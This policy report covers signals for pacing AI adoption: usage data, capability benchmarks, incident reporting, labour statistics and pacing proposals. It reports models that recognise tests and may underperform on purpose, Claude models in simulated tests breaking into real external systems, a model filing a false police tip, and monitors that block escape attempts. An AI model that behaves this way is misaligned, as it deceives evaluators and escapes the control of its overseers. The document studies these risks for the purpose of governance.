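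If five of a law firm's 200 staff ask a free chatbot a question every week, the firm counts fully as an adopter in the Census survey. In a survey of its workers, the adoption rate would be 2.5%, and in Ramp's data it would be zero, because nobody paid. Active use can also be light. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten report that it has had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over three years.

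### Work that nobody checks

The number of users is an even worse guide to how much work AI does. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Those businesses typically spend $10,200 per employee per month on AI, about 625 times the median firm's $16.32. A regulator could track adoption for a year and miss a large change in use among a few hundred heavy users.

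The harm from AI mistakes also depends on how much of the output people check. Suppose AI gets 2% of tasks wrong. In one company, 1,000 employees each give it 20 tasks a day, check everything and catch 95% of the mistakes, so 20 mistakes a day get through. In another, 50 employees each hand 100 tasks a day to agents and check one in ten. About 90 mistakes a day get through, even though this company has a twentieth as many users and gives AI a quarter as many tasks. The share of tasks that people delegate without review would be a better signal for many harms than the number of users, but nobody publishes it.

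One partial substitute is Anthropic's June Economic Index (2026), which used an automated classifier to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the company's model decided alone. Sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher than ordinary conversations, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. People writing a blog post in a conversation typically went back and forth 13 times, while those using Claude Code typically gave one instruction. The ratings don't measure whether anyone read the post before publishing it. They also cover only one company's products, and Anthropic has changed its method as usage has changed, so successive reports are hard to compare.

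Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looks for evidence that AI agents work while people are away. If agents ran continuously, Sundays would account for 14.3% of the week's tokens. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The data are stronger evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an employee can launch 30 agents on a Tuesday morning without reading any of the results.

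Total spending is a poor measure of AI use because prices change quickly. Kharazian reports that AI spending rose by 1.65% in October while the average price per token fell by 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses bought about 29% more tokens, and a regulator tracking only spending would have missed most of that growth.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of capability. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then records which ones a model completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. A model that completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 10% of 100-hour tasks would have a horizon of about ten hours. Those ten hours are the time a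 person would need for the task, which the model may finish in minutes.

METR updates its time-horizon measure irregularly, most recently on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it keeps running out of them. In a progress report, METR (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated in February. According to Understanding AI, METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was five to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range spans almost 15 months of progress. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could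 do. A trigger based on time horizons would therefore be least reliable for the newest models, which an authority would most want to catch.

METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn, in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new set includes work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Horizons also vary by type of work. In a January note, METR (2026) put them 40–100 times lower for operating a computer by sight than for software, a gap of about two years if both double at the same rate. A regulator therefore can't use any single horizon to predict when AI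 will be able to do the work of, say, an insurance office.

METR is also piloting a test that measures people and models together. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Measuring people and models together is closer to what matters for adoption, although this test covers only one task.

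### Indexes and paid projects

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is convenient for regulators because it gives every model one number and Epoch can add harder tests when old ones become too easy. But models can rank differently on the overall index than on a specific skill a regulator may care about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A limit of 165 on the overall index, meant to restrain models that might write dangerous code, would therefore block GPT-6 Astra but allow Fable 5.1, which scores higher on software.

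High scores also don't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that now lead the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to commercial work. It tests agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the odds of success improve by the same factor over the next 13 months as they did over the last 13, the best score will be about 95%, too close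 to the maximum for the index to measure much further progress.

Fable 5.2 got its score with a setting that makes the model work harder on each task. Companies now have good reason to choose such settings because high scores attract customers. If a high score led to a cap, they would prefer settings that lowered their scores, as Goodhart's law predicts. Past scores are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the same benchmark would be as a trigger for a cap.

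### Recognised tests and hidden models

Some models can tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of both. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people, and newer models may well be better at it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. One that deliberately underperforms will look less capable than it is, and a regulator could then allow it to be adopted too quickly. Adding more questions of the same kind won't correct either error. Testers can make their tasks more realistic, for instance by adapting records of actual use, but they can't be sure that a model hasn't recognised the test.

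Public scores also lag behind the capabilities of companies' internal models. Time horizons could double in the four months between Anthropic's first Mythos model and the general release. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot properly check that estimate, and neither could a regulator without legal access to the evidence.

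### From capability to use to harm

Capability scores would be valuable leading indicators if capability reliably came before use and use before harm. Capability usually does come before use, but the interval varies too much to plan around. OpenAI finished training the model series behind ChatGPT in early 2022 and released the chatbot that November. Because it was free and needed no approval, mass use followed within two months. By contrast, an autonomous AI test for diabetic eye disease was still little used five years after the FDA authorised it.

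Over the past year, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by less than half. The two scales aren't comparable, but a regulator who used the score to predict business adoption would have greatly overestimated its growth.

Use can also rise without any advance at the frontier, and an authority that tracked only the most capable models would have no warning of it. Customer support teams accounted for 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June 2026 and 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks this kind of work suits cheap, fast models better than the most capable ones. Ramp's index of token prices had fallen by 41% since March, so lower prices may explain the increase better than improved capabilities do.

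The second half of the claim is weaker. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer could use the model involved. Some harm also comes from a lack of capability. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. That harm may decline as models invent fewer cases, even while use grows, although users may check citations less often.

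AI use is most likely to rise before harm appears when the harm depends on many people using AI, as with changes in pupils' study habits. Use is a poor guide to cyberattacks, because a few people with a capable model can do great damage. The important signal there is how soon attackers can get the capability. According to Anthropic, a Chinese model had nearly caught up with Mythos after about eight months.

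### What an authority can get now

A public body needs no new powers to follow most of these signals. The Census Bureau and Eurostat already run their surveys, and Ramp, Anthropic, METR and Epoch publish their results. A public body can also pay for access to a released model and test it the same day, though it will need skilled staff and unpublished tasks.

A regulator can't see unreleased models, or how much work customers hand to agents, unless AI companies agree to share this information or the law compels them to. The European Commission can already compel makers of general-purpose models to provide such information. Most other authorities depend on voluntary agreements, under which the company can decide what to leave out.

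The Census Bureau could fill one gap at little expense by asking businesses how much of AI's output employees check before using it. It has already used a supplement to its survey to ask which business functions and worker tasks involve AI, and the new question could reach the whole panel in twelve weeks. If the Bureau later changed the wording, it could keep asking some businesses the old question for a few months so that the two series overlapped. The answers would still be rough, because the person filling in the form may not know how much checking goes on, particularly in the large firms that use AI most.

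## Signals of harm, job loss and readiness

Some measurements track harm from AI, job losses and institutions' ability to cope with faster adoption more directly than figures on use and capability, which don't show any of these. An authority needs to know what each measurement counts, how soon the count is available, how much AI use it covers and whether it has ever predicted anything.

### Incident databases

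The AI Incident Database has collected cases of harm and near-harm from AI since 2020, mostly from news stories. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find such stories in the world's press. A case can appear in either within days, but usually only if a journalist writes about it.

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The count doesn't adjust for people's growing exposure to AI, and no single measure of exposure would suit every kind of incident. For example, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million between late 2023 and late 2024, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by almost half. That rate is wrong too, because many of the incidents involve deepfakes or self-driving cars and have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

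Journalists also lose interest in familiar harms. Two New York lawyers made headlines in 2023 for citing cases invented by ChatGPT, but similar briefs are no longer news. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, collects court decisions that deal with invented material, and his list passed 1,000 cases in 2026. It misses inventions that no judge noticed, but it doesn't depend on press coverage, and the total number of court filings is a sensible denominator for calculating a rate. A regulator would probably learn more from a dozen narrow registers like this one than from a single database of all AI harms.

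### What companies must report

Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. In the EU, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days, and less time for deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, but the main rules for those systems don't start until December 2027.

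These laws should produce few reports. California's definition covers events such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. One such report could justify action, but an authority couldn't calculate a useful rate from so few, and a year without any would be weak evidence of safety. California's reporting deadline also starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that searches less carefully has fewer incidents to report.

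### Finding out late

AI incidents can take a long time to discover. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them. According to CBS News, the company did so on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

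The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented any harm to the investigation but also left the police with no reason to look. The reporting laws would not have helped, because a single false tip falls far short of California's definition and the deadline would have started only when Anthropic found the tip. To shorten such delays, a regulator would need to set a deadline for searching as well as for reporting. It could, for instance, give developers a week to review every test session that had live internet access.

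A search for incidents can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers tests in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real outside systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. It overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and discovered a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass, and found no other incidents as serious.

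The incident rate depends heavily on what is counted as exposure. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is more informative because a model with no internet connection can't break into anything, though a company that wanted to look safe would prefer to report the first.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time filter the company has since added. When a model tries aggressively to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the detection delay from months to moments for the attempts the filter recognises.

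### Japan's data breaches

Japan has much better data on cyberattacks, because companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The table uses counts from the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, in *Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access*. The figures are preliminary and exclude finance and telecoms.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people | Reports with size still unknown |
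|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 24% |

The daily rate of reports in October was five times September's, a rise that is obvious without statistics. An authority that used April to June as its baseline could have noticed the rise earlier. If reports were independent, chance would produce a month like July less than 1% of the time. If they tended to arrive in pairs, July would be borderline evidence of a rise and August would be fairly convincing.

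But April to June may not have been normal. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), companies reported 1,256 incidents in the previous fiscal year, an average of 105 a month. April's count was already 58% above that average. If the two series are comparable, a trigger based on the previous year would have fired in spring, about six months before the surge.

The total number of leaks, most of them small, was a better leading indicator than the number of the largest leaks. There were more of the largest leaks in April than in August or September, and their number jumped only in October. Information on size also arrived late when it mattered most. In almost a quarter of October's reports, companies hadn't yet established how many people were affected.

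The number of reports doesn't measure the number of attacks. If a company has outsourced its data handling, both it and its contractor may report the same leak. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an attack on 13 November on a service called KARTE that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, that one attack would add more to the total than all the incidents from April to mid-October. Such clusters probably account for some of October's surge, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, because leaks affecting more than a million people rose even faster than reports overall.

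It is harder to determine how much of the rise AI caused. ScanNetSecurity reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to survey targets and break in. The attackers had examined web systems exhaustively and then taken personal data fairly quickly. This pattern suggests AI use, but people can also do this with ordinary scanning software, and the office's judgement isn't an estimate of AI's share. Official warnings between 6 and 9 October may also have prompted companies to check their systems and report leaks they would otherwise have found later.

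The breach count is a good reason to improve security quickly, but a poor trigger for slowing AI adoption. Investigators could examine a random sample of 100 breaches for traces of AI. If they found traces in 60, the share among all breaches would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The sample would not show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI or which models the attackers used, and an authority setting the pace of adoption would need to know both. If the attackers ran freely downloadable models, slowing the use of AI in Japanese offices would not have stopped them, and might have deprived defenders of a useful tool.

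### When experts can't tell how high the risk is

Regulators can't count harms from a disaster that hasn't happened, so for the gravest risks they rely on assessments of the models themselves. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher level of risk.

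That reservation greatly weakens a reassuring result. Suppose that, before any assessment, there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods never raise a false alarm. If they detect a high risk nine times in ten, a finding of "low" reduces that chance to about 1%. If they detect it only three times in ten, the chance is still about 7%. The finding is "low" in both cases, so a trigger tied to it could fail to activate when the risk is high.

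The review also had limited independence. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. So outside experts couldn't settle whether the models had crossed it, even with extensive non-public data. Unlike a limit of eight injuries, a threshold that depends on judgement needs someone with the authority to decide whether it has been crossed.

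The ratings do change, though. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also belatedly discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters, which affected its assessment of chemical and biological risks. An unnoticed fault in a safeguard can make earlier ratings wrong, and a rule based only on the latest rating cannot correct for that.

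Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing companies' safety claims is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the published alignment tests. She wants the evidence to be open so that other researchers can examine it and might at least develop methods that a regulator could eventually use.

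### Young workers and everybody else

Governments have counted jobs for much longer than they have assessed AI models, but economists still disagree about whether AI is reducing employment. The most worrying evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records for millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company, and sorts occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI.

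By July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, after researchers adjusted for changes that affected a firm's whole workforce. That November, they revised the estimate to about 16%. Employment of young software developers was nearly 20% below its late 2022 peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.

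Removing firm-wide changes answers the objection that technology companies were simply having a bad few years, but it doesn't account for changes that hit junior programmers in particular. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, many companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and a US tax change made software development more expensive. All of this happened before most firms had done much with ChatGPT.

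The Yale Budget Lab used the government's monthly household survey to measure how fast the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American labour market. In October 2025 it reported that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than at the same stage of the internet's spread. The change had begun to speed up before ChatGPT's release. The lab's updates in early 2026 still showed no clear break in the trend.

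For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. By the end of 2024, their earnings and hours had not changed noticeably compared with those of other workers, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

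These studies conflict less than they seem to. If people aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of workers, and a fifth of them had highly exposed jobs, a 13% fall in that group would remove about 0.2% of all jobs and barely change the national mix of occupations. The Danish study's comparison of individual workers would miss graduates who were never hired, although its comparison of workplaces should show whether employers that encouraged chatbots were cutting staff. All three sets of results are therefore compatible with a small, concentrated effect on young Americans, but also with a temporary slump in software hiring.

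### Why hiring moves first

An employer that needs fewer people can often avoid layoffs by leaving vacancies unfilled. If 150 of a firm's 1,000 staff leave each year, it can shrink by 5% in a year by hiring 100 people instead of 150. That cuts its hiring by a third without making anyone redundant. A graduate who would have got one of the 50 unfilled jobs may take work in a café, return to university or stop looking, and none of these adds to unemployment. She will not appear in claims for unemployment benefit either, because in most American states people need a work history to qualify.

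Evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. In January, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas linked the fall in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI mainly to fewer entrants finding work, rather than to layoffs. In March, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But they also found that young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, though it isn't clear which result would suit it.

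A regulator could track how many people under 26 start jobs exposed to AI, compared with how many start less exposed jobs at the same firms. Payroll companies could supply the figures within weeks. The main weakness is that exposure measures usually describe what AI could do in an occupation, not how much a particular employer uses it. The Census Bureau's adoption survey could fill that gap if officials linked its answers to payroll records.

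Asking employers directly works less well. Since March 2025, New York has required companies that give notice of mass layoffs to state whether automation was a reason. In the first year, hardly any said it was. Some of those that said no may have been telling the truth, but a company has little to gain by admitting it, and the form doesn't cover jobs left unfilled.

Nobody yet knows whether falling recruitment of young people predicts wider job losses, because no wider losses attributable to AI have followed. A government could reasonably respond to the signal by expanding help for young jobseekers, which would do little harm if the alarm proved false, but it would need stronger evidence to tax automation.

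### Using the time

Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra months. If a new model could help attackers exploit 1,000 flaws in hospital software and hospitals fixed 200 a month, a three-month delay would leave 400 flaws to exploit. If the hospitals fixed none, they would suffer the same attacks three months later and go without the model in the meantime. An authority can use measures of readiness to see which of these is happening.

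For software, the obvious measure is how long users take to install a fix once it is available. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as known targets of attack. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for such flaws within five days. If organisations fix flaws at that pace, about 94% would still be unfixed on day five. Cutting the 55 days to ten would still leave 71% unfixed, so a government that wanted to use a slowdown well would promote automatic updates instead of urging people to hurry.

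The time a supplier needs to roll back an AI system could mislead regulators about how quickly its users would recover. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. A regulator would learn more by having a hospital switch off its AI system for a day and measuring how many patients the staff could still treat.

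Regulators also need to measure their own speed. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but headcount is a poor guide to how many days they would need to test a new model or check a report like Amazon's on Fable 5. Japan's response to the October breaches gives some idea of how much longer it takes to set a new standard than to issue a warning. Officials held an emergency meeting on 8 October and sent companies advice the next day. The regulator's draft guidance, which recommended measures such as multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in), was open for comment until 27 November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). A signal that gives two weeks' notice leaves enough time to issue a warning but not to set a new standard.

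Auditors are scarcer than officials. Akinai (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six people from METR nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team. If five developers each released four major models a year, and auditing each model took six people eight weeks, the work would need about 21 full-time auditors. Employing them would cost little compared with what the developers spend, but few people have the skills. A backlog of unaudited models would be a sensible reason to slow releases, as long as someone was training more auditors in the meantime.

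Retraining takes longest to assess. Governments can count course places immediately, but the useful figure is how much more participants earn afterwards than similar people who applied and didn't get in. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed American programmes that trained people for particular industries and chose participants at random. Earnings rose by roughly 12–34%, but the programmes screened applicants carefully, so they might raise earnings less for a typical displaced worker. A government that began such a programme when layoffs started would wait at least two years to learn whether it worked.

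Slower automation protects existing workers even if no one retrains them, which makes them the main exception to the idea that extra time is wasted without preparation. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7% of workers in routine jobs move to other occupations each year. At that rate, an employer could cut 10% of these jobs over four years just by not replacing the workers who leave, but over two years departures would cover only about half the cut. Slower automation does less for young people, because they can't be hired into the jobs that employers leave unfilled.

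Broad readiness scores have a discouraging record. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for pandemic preparedness, and both had high death rates from Covid-19 a few months later. An analysis that adjusted for age and uncounted deaths found that countries with higher scores did somewhat better. But the index mostly recorded which plans and institutions a country had, and couldn't show whether leaders would use them. Authorities preparing for AI would do better to run drills and record how long people take to respond.

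## Proposed rules that would tie AI's speed to signals

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI. Several people have since proposed such tools, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still complained in November that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He defines it as a country going faster with AI while its security and institutions can cope, and slower when they can't. Few of the proposals would adjust the speed in this way. Most would slow AI's development rather than its use, and some of the best known are fixed delays.

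### The proposals

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published four options in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause in improving frontier models, until the government has one of the other three ready. In September Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on limits with their governments' help. His November essay outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises that proposal and the steps that Anthropic is taking on its own. The last row of the table is an accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

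| Proposal | Signal | Trigger | Who decides | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures: compute shares | A capability index | Not specified | Government, with auditors | Companies shift computing power from research to customers and safety | Government lowers the required shares |
| AI Futures: research lag | Age of the model | Under nine months old | Government | Model may not do AI research | At nine months |
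| AI Futures: risk ceiling | Assessors' estimate of existential risk | 1% a month | Government, with assessors | Company must reduce its risk | Estimate falls below the ceiling |
| Proposed law: waiting period | Completion of a much more capable model | Completion | An agency | Model may not help improve later ones | After 60–90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
| Proposed law: capability thresholds | Capability, safety and security | Capability passes a threshold without matching safety | Government | No training or release | Safety and security catch up |
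| Anthropic: waiting period | Completion of a model that advances the frontier | Completion | Anthropic | Model may not help improve later ones | After 14 days |
| Anthropic: training delay | Its own security and alignment | Below its new standard | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model waits | January at the earliest |
| Anthropic: release pause | Its filters against misuse | Below its own standard | Anthropic | No general release of new frontier models | Filters improve |
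| White House accord | Audit findings | None | Each company | Company fixes the fault | No slowdown to end |

Anthropic's release pause is the only proposal that limits use but not development. The risk ceiling and the capability thresholds could limit both. The compute shares, the research lag, the two waiting periods and the training delay limit only development, and the accord limits neither.

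The research lag and both waiting periods are fixed timelines, although their supporters call them pacing. Each starts when a company finishes a model and ends on schedule, whatever anyone discovers in the meantime. The agency's power to extend the legal wait would make it partly adaptive, but Amodei describes no power to shorten it, and Schrepel warned against this kind of one-sided rule.

### Less research, more customers

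AI companies use most of their computing power to develop new models and to run existing ones for customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring a company to use, for example, at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work, auditors would make them publish the code and results of their safety research, with few exceptions. The government would track AI capability, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and some private tests, and adjust the required percentages as it changes.

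This proposal comes closest to an adaptive rule for development, but it has no published formula like the one in Germany's breathing cap. Companies would not know how many index points would raise their minimum from 70% to 80%.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes a simpler version, which would require companies to publish audited disclosures of how they use their computing power and would cap research into new capabilities. In the paper's example, this research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would have 2.7 times as much computing power to sell and would probably have to cut its prices. A rule that slowed development could therefore speed up adoption. People who mainly fear self-improving AI might accept that trade-off, but those concerned about entry-level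 jobs or fraud would have more reason to worry.

The audits matter for other proposals too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could get round almost any limit on AI research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) tentatively rates a cap on research compute as about equal to a deployment lag or slightly better. It favours using both if politics allows, since a cap slows research at once and a lag does more in the long run.

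### A ceiling on risk

A ceiling on risk would let each company choose how to stay below it. For instance, a company could use an AI design that was safer but ten times less efficient. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought such a ceiling would be the best system if governments could run it well.

The example ceiling of 1% existential risk a month is loose. A company that stayed just under it for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. The ceiling would also be hard to enforce, because experts' estimates of extreme AI risks can differ by a factor of 100. One qualified assessor might put a company's risk at 0.1% a month and another at 10%.

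Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar objection to rules that let a company proceed if it can persuade auditors that its model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models. He also thinks such rules act too late, like a driver who plans to brake at the edge of a cliff. The first objection also applies to Amodei's capability thresholds, because someone has to judge whether safety has kept up. A cap on computing power requires no such judgement, but it slows even companies whose research is safe.

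### How much time a wait buys

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested his proposed legal waiting period in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

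The delay is short because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. After four generations, it is 120 days behind. If each new model increased the speed by a quarter, the company would lose 12 days per generation, or 48 days after four.

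In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the same group's modelling to estimate that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay them by two and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research would cause a delay of about a year. All these estimates depend on one group's view of events that have never happened, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact delays.

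In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He supposes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond human control, so the waits would delay that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This assumes no progress during the waits. If research continued at half speed, the delay would be 42 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

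Lifland, reacting to the same essay, is less dismissive, calling the effect of the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and seeing value in practising this way of pacing. That is a fair defence of the wait as an experiment, provided Anthropic publishes what it learns, including any breaches. But 14 days is too short to reveal problems that surface slowly. For example, Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip.

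### An accord without a trigger

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces the text of the White House accord, most of which sets out four layers of checks. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator must also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board must oversee everyone involved.

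These checks could produce useful signals, but the accord doesn't specify any result that would require a company to slow down, or name an outsider who could make it do so. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but such a law would require audits without setting a particular speed.

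In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the joint commitment only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

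### Washington and antitrust law

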